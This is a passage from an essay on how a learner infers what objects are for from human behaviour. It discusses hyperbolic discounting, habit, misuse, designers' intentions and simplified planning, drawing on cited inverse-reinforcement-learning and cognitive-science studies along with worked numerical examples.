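A constant discount factor, however low, never makes a person change their mind just because time has passed. Moving three steps closer to two rewards multiplies the value of both by the same amount, so the better one stays better. People are less steady than this. Many would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model this with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward at delay $d$ by

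$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where a larger $k$ means steeper discounting. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, well short of $100. A month ahead the comparison is between $3.23 for the $100 and $3.44 for the $110, so waiting wins. When the thirtieth day comes round, the person switches to the $100.

How such people behave depends on whether they see the switch coming. A naive hyperbolic discounter expects their future self to weigh things up as they do now. A sophisticated one predicts correctly that the future self will be tempted. In the formal model, a person who is planning for a moment $d$ steps ahead values an action $a$ in situation $s$ at

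$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + E\left[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\right]$$

where $U$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is what the person expects to do there. The naive planner works out $a'$ as if the delay were still $d+1$. The sophisticated planner works it out with a delay of zero, because that will be the delay when the moment arrives. Both act on a delay of zero in the present, so only the sophisticated planner predicts their own actions correctly.

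In an invented example with $k = 1$, a doughnut worth 4 is three steps away and a healthy lunch worth 8 is five steps away on the same road. At the start, the doughnut's discounted value is 1.00 and the lunch's is 1.33, so a naive person sets off for lunch. At the doughnut shop's door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the lunch, still two steps away, only 2.67, so the naive person goes in. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes a detour that avoids the shop but adds a step. Lunch by that route has a discounted value of 1.14 at the start, which is still higher than the doughnut's.

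Evans and colleagues set up almost this situation on a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut chain. Their naive character, Alice, walks towards the café, comes to the second branch on the way and eats there. A learner that assumes consistent goals can only treat her behaviour as noise, because neither preference explains the walk. If she preferred the café, she should have carried on, and if she preferred doughnuts, she should have gone to the closer branch. A learner that allows for naive planning infers that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by much, since a large enough difference would have kept her walking to the café.

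In another test, the same person went to the doughnut shop in two episodes and to the café in a third. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the café trip followed a long route best explained as an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 human judges, 54% also thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café, but better evidence that they do not simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

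Two further experiments show when people attribute behaviour to temptation. In one, 120 participants who had twice seen the character walk efficiently to the café rated temptation as the best explanation of the odd routes. In the other, 71 participants saw one route without any history and wrote their own explanations. They tended to suggest that the character didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, falsely believed that a noodle shop was open, or liked one branch better. The model also ranked false beliefs and preferences above time inconsistency for this route. A single episode is therefore weak evidence of which bias is at work, and a learner that allowed for temptation but not for ignorance would mistake one for the other.

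Unmodelled temptation can make the learner rank two options in the wrong order. This is more serious for categories than a wrong but positive $\beta$, which could never rank the knife above the opener. Knowing only that people discount in some unusual way does not help much. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), even unlimited data on such people's behaviour can leave their rewards too ambiguous to plan for somebody who discounts differently.

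Some functional categories exist only because people are inconsistent. One of them includes locks that people put on their own biscuit tins. Suppose the biscuits and the benefit of going without them have the same values and delays as the doughnut and the lunch. In the morning, going without is worth 1.33 and giving in is worth 1.00, but by evening the person will give in if the tin is unlocked. Locking it in the morning secures the difference of 0.33, so it is worth a small effort. For a person with a constant discount factor, the lock would only remove an option that they would have turned down anyway. A learner that assumes a constant discount factor therefore has to find another purpose for the lock, such as keeping out children or mice. It would make the same mistake with website blockers and with savings accounts that penalise withdrawals. No margin prevents this mistake, because the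 purpose these objects share does not exist in the learner's model of people. This follows from the formula, though nobody appears to have tested it on a learner of categories.

### Not thinking far enough ahead

People can also be short-sighted without undervaluing the future. Someone who locks themselves out of the house cares about getting back in, but did not think about the key before leaving. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, using the gem-and-key mazes described earlier, where each key works only once. In one maze, a player heading for a red gem spends a key on the first of two doors without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, eighteen human observers recognised that the player wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann-rational model's inference shifted towards a yellow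 gem, because that was now the only gem the player could reach without a key.

A model in which people plan a few steps at a time and sometimes make mistakes gave the same answer as the observers about the red gem. Across all 16 recordings, its inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with theirs. It did slightly worse than the Boltzmann-rational model on the recordings in which the player only took a few false steps, so the richer model isn't better for every kind of mistake.

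The maze suggests that a learner of categories can make an error that no choice of discount factor would fix. The player used the key to get to the red gem. If the learner takes the failed attempt as evidence of a different goal, it will assign the key the wrong purpose. It will make this mistake most often with objects that people use in long, error-prone tasks.

### Goals that change

So far the person has had one underlying goal. Suppose now that the goal itself depends on the time of day. When shopping, a person chooses healthy food over treats 90% of the time, and in the evening only 20% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, healthy food is worth 2.20 more than treats in the shop and 1.39 less in the evening. A learner that assumes one stable goal pools the choices. If there are equally many of each, it sees healthy food chosen 55% of the time and infers a difference of

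$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

With a difference this small, healthy food and treats look like nearly equivalent members of one category, "things to eat". The learner misses that people use one group to stay healthy and the other for comfort after a long day. Ten thousand choices would narrow the estimate to between 0.16 and 0.24, so the learner would be confident that the two groups barely differ.

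The pooled figure also depends on which choices the observer records. With three evening choices for every shopping choice, the person chooses healthy food only 37.5% of the time, and its estimated value is 0.51 below that of treats. With the proportions reversed, the estimate is 0.97 above treats. An observer using a kitchen camera would therefore infer the opposite preference from one using the same person's supermarket receipts.

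The same arithmetic applies to two housemates with different tastes, or to one person cooking for guests on Saturdays. If the learner is given who was choosing and when, it can fit each context separately and recover the 2.20 and the −1.39. But the relevant context may be missing from the data, or present among many other details with nothing to mark it as important.

A changed choice is also weaker evidence of a changed goal than it seems. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, studied people who choose in advance and then choose again later, when they may have learned something relevant. They proved that very few patterns of revised choices rule out a perfectly consistent person. Someone who buys salad and then eats crisps may have learned in between how hungry or tired they would be. At least three explanations can therefore produce the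 90% and 20% in the shopping data: two goals, one goal with a weakness for immediate rewards, and one goal with new information. These explanations differ on whether the treats serve a purpose that the person would endorse.

### Separating several goals

To separate goals without knowing the context, a learner needs runs of choices, because a 55% rate of healthy single choices could come from one indifferent person or from someone who switches between two opposed goals. Suppose each shopping trip or evening produces five choices. If the person were indifferent, with a 55% chance of making each choice a healthy one, all five would be healthy about 5% of the time. With two goals, all five are healthy about 30% of the time, because most shopping trips are healthy from start to finish.

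Recent methods exploit such runs. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, infer which of several goals is active at each step of a recording, along with the reward for each goal. Their method gives goal $k$ at step $i$ the probability

$$P(z_i = k) = \frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here $\pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a person with goal $k$ would take action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. A small neural network estimates the weight $f_k$, which is the probability of goal $k$ given the history so far. In the food example, if the two goals start out equally probable, one healthy choice raises the probability of the shopping goal to 82%, and a second raises it to 95%. The method alternates between assigning steps to goals and refitting each goal's reward to its assigned steps.

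History matters because people and animals often switch goals after something has built up, such as hunger or frustration. Sheng and colleagues simulated a traveller who becomes more likely to give up each time they meet a barrier. A method that assumed one fixed reward recovered the common, main goal slightly better than their method did, with an average error in value of 2.06 compared with 2.40. It did worse on the rarer goal of giving up, with an error of 6.74 compared with 5.60. A learner that assumes a single goal would probably also recover a small functional category poorly.

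On real data, the method recovered recognisable but low-level goals. Ten thirsty mice explored a maze with 127 locations for seven hours, and the method divided their movements into looking for water, heading home and exploring. It predicted held-out behaviour better than earlier methods. In recordings of people steering a robot arm, it found four phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. An observer learning what tin openers are for would also want to know why the person grasped the tool.

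The researchers had to choose the number of goals themselves. This table gives the average log-likelihood of held-out behaviour for each number of goals. Values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Number of goals | Mice in the maze | People steering a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

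Prediction kept improving up to six goals in both cases, but Sheng and colleagues settled on three for the mice and four for the robot arm. They chose three partly because the maze had two obvious attractions, and four because additional goals captured brief gripper adjustments that nobody could name. These choices were reasonable, but they depended on already knowing roughly what to expect. Testing on held-out data, the usual protection against an overcomplicated model, would have led them to choose more goals in both cases.

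### Inventing purposes to absorb a poor fit

The gripper adjustments show the opposite failure to pooling. When the human model cannot explain people's behaviour with one goal, a learner that can add goals can often improve the fit by inventing another. The same would happen with the safety devices from earlier, whose inferred benefits run from 6.3 down to 1.0 although all five are truly worth 10. A joint learner that assumes members of a category differ by about 0.5 could not fit them into one group, so it would create several, perhaps "strong" and "weak" safety devices. The extra groups would result only from the wrong assumption about how far ahead people look.

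The theorem by Cai and colleagues on the number of groups, mentioned earlier, bears on this problem. It concerns finite mixture models, which assume that each observation comes from one of $k$ groups and that the observations in each group follow a distribution of a given form, such as a bell curve. The learner starts with some prior probability for every possible $k$. Suppose that the observations are independent draws from a distribution that no finite number of groups of the assumed form can reproduce exactly. Then, for every finite $k$,

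$$P(k \mid X_1,\dots,X_N) \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty$$

with probability one, where $X_1,\dots,X_N$ are the observations. In other words, the learner eventually rejects every number of groups, including the right one. The theorem has four further conditions:

- The prior gives some probability to mixtures that come as close as one likes to the true distribution, measured by KL divergence.
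- A small change in a group's parameters makes only a small change in its distribution.
- No two different sets of groups and weights produce the same overall distribution.
- If a group's parameters run off to extremes, its distribution becomes either infinitely spread out or infinitely concentrated.

Bell curves with unknown means and variances satisfy the last three. In the proof, the learner's overall distribution gets arbitrarily close to the true one with enough data. But mixtures of at most $k$ groups always stay some minimum distance away from it, so the learner has to keep adding groups to get closer.

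The effect also appears with modest amounts of data. Cai and colleagues fitted bell curves to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. The learner inferred two groups when the data came from two bell curves, but when the data came from two slightly more pointed distributions, the number of groups kept rising as the sample grew. The number also kept rising when only 1% of the data came from a distribution of the wrong shape. With measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells, the learner inferred the accepted number of cell types from 100 cells, but too many as the sample grew towards 3,008. Setting a maximum number of groups doesn't solve the problem, because the learner typically ends up at the maximum.

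The theorem may apply only partly to categories inferred from behaviour. Its central condition, that the learner assumes the wrong form for each group, almost certainly holds. A learner that groups demonstrations by goal models each group by combining its human model with one goal, and every human model is misspecified. The other conditions are less likely to hold. Successive actions by one person are not independent draws. Single choices between two foods violate the requirement that different groupings produce different data, since countless mixtures of goals give a 55% choice rate. And if the human model is badly wrong, adding goals may never bring it close to real behaviour, in which case the theorem does not predict what the learner will do.

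The limit in the theorem also refers to the number of things being grouped. A company with millions of recorded journeys could get close to that limit, but a learner sorting the objects in one house cannot, because it has perhaps a few hundred and watching people use them more often adds no new ones. For object categories, the theorem is a reason to distrust an inferred number of purposes, especially if that number rises as more objects are added, but it does not predict how many spurious categories will appear.

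A different approach is to group behaviour before inferring any goals, so that a wrong human model cannot affect the groups. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) do this in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They train a neural network to place similar movements close together, cluster the results without fixing the number of clusters, and only then infer a reward for each cluster. They compared this with an earlier method that infers groups and rewards together and must be given the number of groups. On a simulated hopping robot with three true behaviours, the new method had a perfect adjusted Rand index of 1.00 without being given the number. The earlier method also scored 1.00 when given the correct number, but only 0.36 when given six and 0.13 when given twelve.

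On a simulated robot arm that reaches for targets, however, the new method found twelve groups instead of six because it separated elbow-up from elbow-down movements towards the same goal. Its adjusted Rand index was 0.63. Splitting six equal groups in half would give 0.62, so the elbow split explains almost all of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. The inferred rewards were also less accurate, because each one penalised the other elbow position, although elbow position did not affect the true reward. Their average distance from the true reward was 0.71, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for the earlier method when it was given the correct number of groups. Combining the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which groups belong together.

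Mone and colleagues see the finer groups as an advantage, since an engineer may want to choose the elbow position. But finer groups would be a mistake for functional categories, because a learner that grouped tools by movement would separate the hinged tin opener from the hooked blade, and might well put the blade back with the bottle opener.

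## Habit and misuse

How often people use an object for a task is usually good evidence of what the object is for, but it is poor evidence when they are acting out of habit or misusing the object.

### The old knife and the new opener

In the kitchen example, the opener is worth 1.99 more than the knife, and people who compare the two take the knife 12% of the time. Suppose now that the household opened its tins with the knife for years before buying the opener. For a share $h$ of the tins, somebody still grabs the knife out of habit, and for the rest they choose as before. The knife's share of all the choices is then

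$$h + 0.12(1-h)$$

A learner that ignores habit treats every choice as a comparison between the tools. With $\beta = 1$, it infers these differences in value:

| Share of choices made from habit | Knife's share of all choices | Inferred advantage of the opener | Inferred tin-opening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1.99 | Opener |
| 0.1 | 21% | 1.34 | Opener |
| 0.3 | 38% | 0.47 | Opener |
| 0.43 | 50% | 0.0 | Neither |
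| 0.5 | 56% | −0.24 | Knife |

At $h = 0.3$ the learner infers only a quarter of the true difference in value between the tools but still labels them correctly. The label flips once the knife gets more than half of the choices, which happens when $h$ exceeds $0.38/0.88$, or about 0.43. Under a stricter membership rule that required an object to be worth at least 1.5 more than the knife, a habit share of about 7% would be enough to exclude the opener from the category.

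Watching for longer does not correct the mistake. With $h = 0.5$ and 1,000 tins, the rough 95% range for the opener's advantage is −0.37 to −0.12, so the learner would be confident that the knife is the better tool. The effect on the inferred label depends on the kind of modelling error as well as its size. At the point where the label flips, the model's KL divergence from actual behaviour is about 0.43. Assuming a $\beta$ of 3.3 instead of 1 gives the same divergence, but the learner still infers that the opener is better.

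Adding habit to the human model solves the problem only if the learner can find out how strong the habit is. A knife share of 38% fits an advantage of 0.47 with no habit, 1.21 with a habit share of 0.2, or 1.99 with a habit share of 0.3. Biases are generally hard to separate from goals, but habits depend on a person's history, which gives the learner some evidence. For example, guests who never used the household's knife don't have the habit, so their choices would reveal the full 1.99.

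Change over time is another clue. If the habit share fell from 0.5 in the first month to 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third, the knife's share would fall from 56% to 34% and then 23%. A learner with fixed values and no model of habit cannot explain this trend. If it could add goals, it might infer that the household used to want something only the knife provides.

### How people allow for habits

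In psychology, a habit is usually an action that somebody repeats because it brought rewards in the past, without working out what it will bring now. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an earlier experiment on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training kept going. An observer who assumed that the second group was planning would conclude that they still wanted the food. The household's habit could be even harder to break, because the knife still opens tins, so each use brings a reward.

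Gershman and colleagues tested whether people make allowances for each other's habits. They showed 264 adults a map on which a character took the shortest route home from work, either twice or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Among participants who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the character would take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. Real people are probably less flexible than these predictions imply. In a virtual-maze study that the researchers cite, most participants overlooked half of the available shortcuts after repeating a maze nine times.

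Participants seemed to understand habits reasonably well when prompted. When the instructions mentioned that the character might have formed a habit, 51 participants put the chance of taking the old route at about 30% after five days of commuting, rising to around 50% after many more. Another 33 answered the same questions without any mention of habit, and their predictions barely changed with the number of days. The average correlation between days and predictions was 0.57 when habit was mentioned and 0.06 when it was not.

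People more readily expected habits in a short, everyday action. In another set of experiments, a man starts work in an office where the door jams if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted what he would do on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise, even though he had been warned about the office door. When his habit was anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he acted at once and 64 if he hesitated first. Participants also expected him to make more mistakes when he had a lot on his mind.

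Some participants learned that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague for the day. They then chose one of three explanations:

| Explanation | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise | Knobs at home turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to turning knobs this way | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
| He wanted to trap his colleague | 1 | 5 |

A learner whose model of humans does not allow for habits or accidents would be left with the third explanation. In the kitchen, the equivalent mistake would be to conclude that people like what the knife does to the tin.

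These results make people's judgements a doubtful standard for checking the functional categories a learner infers. If people watching the household also underestimate habit, they may wrongly agree with the learner that the knife is the tin-opening tool. Gershman and colleagues suspect that people attribute too little to habit, but their experiments did not measure how often the habits really occur.

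The speed of a choice could also be useful evidence. Suppose that habit governs half of the hurried choices in the kitchen and a tenth of the unhurried ones. The learner would infer an advantage of −0.24 for the opener from the hurried choices alone, and 1.34 from the unhurried ones alone. The gap is a sign that something other than the tools' values is affecting the choices, and the unhurried figure is much closer to the truth.

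### Four explanations of odd use

Misuse is harder to model than habit, because several quite different things look the same from outside. Suppose that someone levers the lid off a tin of paint with a screwdriver. There are at least four possible explanations:

- An unusual goal: they want scratches around the rim, because the tin is a prop in a play.
- A mistaken belief: they think the screwdriver is a paint-tin opener.
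- A deliberate makeshift: they know that an opener would work better, but there isn't one in the house.
- A slip: they meant to pick up the opener that was lying next to the screwdriver.

The learner should treat each explanation differently. If the person had the unusual goal of scratching the rim, their use of the screwdriver is evidence about scratching rims but little evidence about opening paint. If they had a mistaken belief, their choice shows what they think the tool is for, although the learner can still see whether it works. If they were making do, their choice shows that the screwdriver is better than whatever else was within reach. A slip shows nothing about the tool, so the learner should ignore it.

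A researcher could distinguish between these cases by putting an opener in plain view. The person using the screwdriver as a makeshift would switch to the opener, and so would the person who slipped, once they noticed. The person who wants scratches would keep using the screwdriver. The person with the mistaken belief might also keep using it until somebody explained what the opener was. Nobody appears to have tested a learner of categories this way, but the test would need only a record of which tools were available.

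That record matters a great deal for makeshifts. Suppose that for opening paint tins an opener is worth 3, a screwdriver 1 and a coin 0. With $\beta = 1$, people choose the screwdriver 12% of the time when the alternative is an opener, and 73% of the time when it is a coin. Forty uses of the screwdriver would be typical of 336 tins in houses where the alternative is an opener, or of 55 tins in houses where it is a coin. A learner that mistook the houses with a coin for houses with an opener would conclude that people chose the screwdriver over a proper opener most of the time.

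### One function or two

Even with a good record of the alternatives, the learner has to decide how much odd use to put down to misuse. Suppose it sees people use a screwdriver 100 times, 60 times to drive screws and 40 times to open tins of paint. If the screwdriver is only for driving screws, and people misuse it at a rate $m$, the log-likelihood of these observations is

$$60\ln(1-m) + 40\ln m$$

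If it has two functions, which people need 60% and 40% of the time, the log-likelihood is $60\ln 0.6 + 40\ln 0.4$, or −67.3. A value closer to zero means a better fit.

| Explanation | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| One function, 5% misuse | −122.9 |
| One function, 10% misuse | −98.4 |
| One function, 20% misuse | −77.8 |
| One function, 30% misuse | −69.6 |
| One function, 40% misuse | −67.3 |
| Two functions | −67.3 |

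With the misuse rate fixed at 5%, the observations are about $10^{24}$ times more probable if the screwdriver has two functions than if it has one. If the rate can be as high as 40%, the two explanations fit equally well, and no number of further observations in the same proportions would distinguish them. Whether the learner groups the screwdriver with the paint-tin openers then depends on its prior assumptions.

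Between these extremes, the learner can treat a high misuse rate as unlikely without ruling it out. For example, it could give the misuse rate the prior density $19(1-m)^{18}$, with a mean of 5%, and treat every split between two functions as equally likely. After averaging over the possible rates and splits, the observations favour two functions by only about 230 to 1. If the learner initially thinks that 1% of tools have a second function, it ends up 70% sure that the screwdriver does. If it starts at 0.1%, it ends up only 19% sure, so the screwdriver's category depends on a prior that hardly anyone would think to examine.

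A learner can estimate the misuse rate from other tools only if it already knows what those tools are for, because otherwise it can't count their odd uses. It therefore needs some categories before it can infer the rest. If it knows what hammers and spanners are for and finds that people put them to odd uses about 5% of the time, a 40% rate for the screwdriver would be surprising.

A better clue is whether the odd uses are all of the same kind. The equal fits in the table depend on the assumption that every misuse of the screwdriver involves a tin of paint. If the learner expected misuse to be spread evenly over ten odd jobs, the log-likelihood with one function would be −159.4 even at a 40% misuse rate, and two functions would fit much better. Expecting an even spread is reasonable for slips, which should be fairly random. It is less reasonable for makeshifts, because people keep going back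 to the screwdriver for its usefulness in lifting lids. It is then hard to say what separates a regular makeshift from a second function.

### What the maker meant and what people do now

People's own judgements about such cases depend on both the maker's intention and current use. Prinzing, Rose and colleagues, in *From Artifacts to Human Lives* (2025), varied the two separately. They give the example of metal tubes that somebody made as drinking straws and other people now use as wind chimes. In their first study, 1,170 American adults each read four short stories and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with a statement about the purpose of the thing described. The stories covered six domains. The table shows how many points each factor added to the ratings.

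| Domain | Original design | Present practice |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 2.48 | 2.33 |
| Social institutions | 2.03 | 3.12 |
| Human lives | 1.87 | 2.42 |
| Sacred objects | 3.20 | 1.02 |
| Animals | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Body parts | 2.09 | 1.22 |

Current use and design have large and almost equal effects on how people categorize artifacts. A learner that tracks only one of them therefore misses about half of what people rely on.

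The balance between original design and present practice is not very stable, however. In another of their studies, with 1,124 participants, original design mattered more for artifacts, shifting ratings by 1.27 to 1.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for present practice. The study also varied who had made each thing and who was using it, which made little difference for artifacts. For institutions, such as a sweet company, participants gave most weight to what the owners wanted, whether the owners had founded the company or were running it now. A learner watching how people use an institution would therefore need to know who owns it.

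How well the object works matters too. Prinzing and colleagues gave 1,136 participants stories in which people used something for a purpose its maker had not intended. For artifacts, ratings were 0.74 points higher if the object served the new purpose very well. Whether the new purpose was morally good made very little difference across the six domains. This favours the screwdriver, which opens paint tins well, over the knife, which opens food tins badly. A learner could make the same distinction by recording how long a task takes or how often it fails.

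Some of these average ratings conceal disagreement. When people used a sacred object in a way its maker had not intended, the average rating was near the middle of the scale, but most participants answered near one end or the other. The effects measured for each person did not split in the same way, so the participants did not seem to form two groups, one always siding with the maker and the other with the users.

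Earlier experiments made people choose between an object's original purpose and its current use. In *Artifacts and Original Intent*, Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008) told stories about such objects to 108 British students and 24 Shuar adults. In one story, a man makes an object out of string to catch fish, a river carries it away, and another man finds it and hangs it between two trees to rest in. Participants had to say whether it was a fishing net or a hammock. The Shuar are an indigenous people in the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting and gardening, and still make many of their own tools. The researchers expected them to care less about the maker's purpose, since people with few tools need to use them flexibly. The Shuar sided with the maker 73.6% of the time and the students 62.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

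In half of the stories, the new owner's whole community used such objects in the new way. This only slightly lowered the share of answers that sided with the maker, from 75.0% to 70.8% among the Shuar and from 64.4% to 59.7% among the students, and neither drop was significant. The result goes against the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that users decide what an artifact is for and that its inventor is just another user. But the stories always mentioned the maker's purpose first, and the students sided with the maker more often as they went through the four stories, which suggests that the exact percentages depend on the procedure.

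A sizeable minority, 47% of the students and 29% of the Shuar, sided with the maker in half of the stories or fewer. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some people may regularly go by current use. Each person had only four stories, so chance could account for the Shuar figure. If every Shuar participant had a 73.6% probability of siding with the maker each time, 29% would do so in half the stories or fewer. The students' scores varied more than chance would predict, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points instead of about 24, so some students probably did lean consistently one way.

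These disagreements arise only for objects whose current use differs from their maker's intention. If one object in twenty is like this, and people classify those objects by the maker's intention 70% of the time, a learner that recovered every current use would disagree with people about 3.5% of all objects. The figure could be many times higher in a workshop full of improvised tools.

### Working back from the design

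A learner can also use inverse planning to infer the maker's intention from the object itself, treating the design as the action to explain. In *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning* (2019), Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner studied this kind of inference by asking 108 adults whether one person had copied another's tool. Copying matters to function because, on Millikan's historical view, a can opener is for opening cans only if people copied it from earlier ones that did so.

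Each tool in the experiment consisted of a coloured handle and a shaped rod, and its purpose was to press a button inside a box. Any rod fitted through the round hole of one box. The other box had a star-shaped hole, which only one rod fitted. If two people choose the same rod, the probability that one copied the other is

$$P(\text{copied} \mid \text{same rod}) = \frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)/R}$$

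where $p$ is the probability of copying before seeing the tools, $e$ is the chance that someone who means to copy picks the wrong rod, and $R$ is the number of rods that would work. The values that best fitted the participants' answers were $p = 0.09$ and $e = 0.1$. With those values, a matching rod raises the probability of copying to 47% if ten rods would work, and to 15% if two would. With only one working rod the probability is 8%, because anyone solving the puzzle would have chosen the same one.

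Participants followed this pattern. When two people had used the same rod, 53% of answers attributed it to copying with the round hole, but only 22% with the star-shaped one. When the handles matched, the figure was about 37% with either box, as expected, since the handle's colour did not affect whether the tool worked. Across all trials, the model explained 75% of the variation in the answers. Models that left out the number of available parts did much worse, and one that left out the shape of the hole did somewhat worse.

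In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts*, Pesowski, Quy and colleagues used the same two boxes to show that young children reason in a similar way. A puppet built the same tool as the child, and the child had to say whether the puppet had copied. Among 160 children aged four and five, 69% said yes when any rod would have worked, and 40% when only one would. In a separate task, 52 children aged seven to nine judged pairs of toy train tracks. They suspected copying in 67% of cases when the tracks took an inefficient route, but in 33% when the route was efficient, since two builders might easily find an efficient route independently.

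The same reasoning can show what a tool was made for. Suppose that 90% of tools made for driving screws have a tip that fits the slot of a screw, and that 5% of tools made for lifting lids also do, by coincidence. A tip that fits then favours the tool having been made for screws by 18 to 1, however often people open paint with it. These numbers are invented. The experiments support the method only indirectly, because they were about copying. The experiment by Ying and colleagues with identical-looking keys is more relevant, since it was about what each key opened. In that study, a model in which designers weigh convenience against giving a clear hint correlated at 0.954 with where people put the keys.

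Inferring function from a design requires a model of the designer, and this model can also be wrong. In one room of the keys experiment, some designers chose an efficient spot for the key where the model predicted a clearer hint. Designers also have habits. If a toolmaker keeps a notch because the previous version had one, a learner that assumes every feature has a purpose will look for a function that the notch does not have. The design also does not show whether the screwdriver has acquired a second function since it was made.

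### Whether there is a correct boundary

The psychologists Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman question whether artifacts have fixed categories. People call the same object a piano stool or an end table, or a bottle or a vase, depending on what they are using it for. Languages also differ substantially in how they group household objects by name. If the groupings shift with the task, a learner whose categories differ from the answer key may be grouping objects for a different task.

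Malt and Sloman's criticism also applies to the experiments on makers and users. "Is it a fishing net or a hammock?" is an odd question about something that has been both, and participants may answer by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. Barrett and colleagues accept that this could have exaggerated a weak preference for the maker's intention. *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts* (Hampton, Storms and colleagues, 2009) provides independent evidence that artifact categories overlap. It found that an object's degrees of membership in contrasting artifact categories tend to add up to more than one, as if the object could be mostly a net and also mostly a hammock. For biological kinds they add up to less than one, which leaves gaps between the categories.

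Disagreement of this kind limits how well any learner can score. If every disputed object were like the average story told to the British students, two students picked at random would agree about it only 53% of the time. A learner that always gave the majority answer would match 62% of the students' answers, and no learner could do better without knowing who was answering. Researchers should measure how far people agree with each other before attributing a learner's errors to its model of humans.

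The objection is more damaging to names than to functional categories as defined here. An object can belong to several functional categories at once, so the learner can infer how good the string object is for fishing and for resting without choosing between net and hammock. The threshold for membership can then depend on the task. Someone clearing a shed of everything that might open a tin of paint wants a low threshold, which includes the screwdriver, while a shopkeeper arranging shelves wants a high one.

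However, some errors do not depend on the choice of threshold. At a habit share of 0.5, the learner in the kitchen ranks the knife above the opener for opening tins, although the opener is worth more for that purpose.

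## Functions that people do not notice

In the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. People often missed the solution, which is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Mark Ho explains that they kept thinking of the box as a container. They accepted the answer when they heard it, so they knew enough about boxes to solve the problem. Psychologists call this error functional fixedness.

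If people did not think of using a box to hold up a candle, an observer who assumed they had considered every option would conclude that a box is no good for that purpose. The experiments closest to showing how a wrong model of people distorts categories deal with this kind of mistake. In them, a learner has to infer both a person's goals and the concepts the person uses to plan.

### What people keep in mind

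Nobody planning a task can think about every object in sight, so people plan with a simplified construal. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose a construal by weighing its usefulness against the mental effort it takes. Their theory, value-guided construal, works as follows:

1. The person picks a set $c$ of causes and effects to consider, such as "that wall would stop me".
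2. They find the best plan, $\pi_c$, for a simplified task that contains only those causes and effects.
3. The plan has a utility, $U(\pi_c)$, which is what it would achieve in the real task, including any collisions with things the person left out.
4. Each detail in the set costs one unit of effort, so the value of the construal is

$$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $|c|$ is the number of details and VOR stands for "value of representation". People choose construals with probability proportional to $\exp(VOR(c)/\alpha)$, where a small $\alpha$ means that they nearly always choose the best one. Ho and his co-authors set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

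Suppose a corkscrew has a small hooked blade on its handle for opening tins, and the proper tin opener is in another room. Thinking of the blade takes 1 unit of effort and saves the walk. The person thinks of the blade 12% of the time if the walk takes 0.8 units, and 88% of the time if it takes 1.2.

In the first experiment to test the theory, 161 participants each steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted these ratings well. But participants might have noticed whatever was near their route, so the researchers designed new mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still determined which route was best. The theory also predicted which obstacles people remembered in these mazes, even after the researchers controlled for what other participants remembered from just looking at the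 mazes or following a marked trail.

It is less clear how people arrive at their construals. Working out exactly what a detail is worth would mean planning with every detail included, which takes more effort than the simplification saves. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people start with almost nothing in mind and add an object only when their imagined route is about to run into it. Chen and colleagues reanalysed two of the maze experiments, in which participants had to hover the mouse over an obstacle to see it. Their account's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with what participants uncovered, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal.

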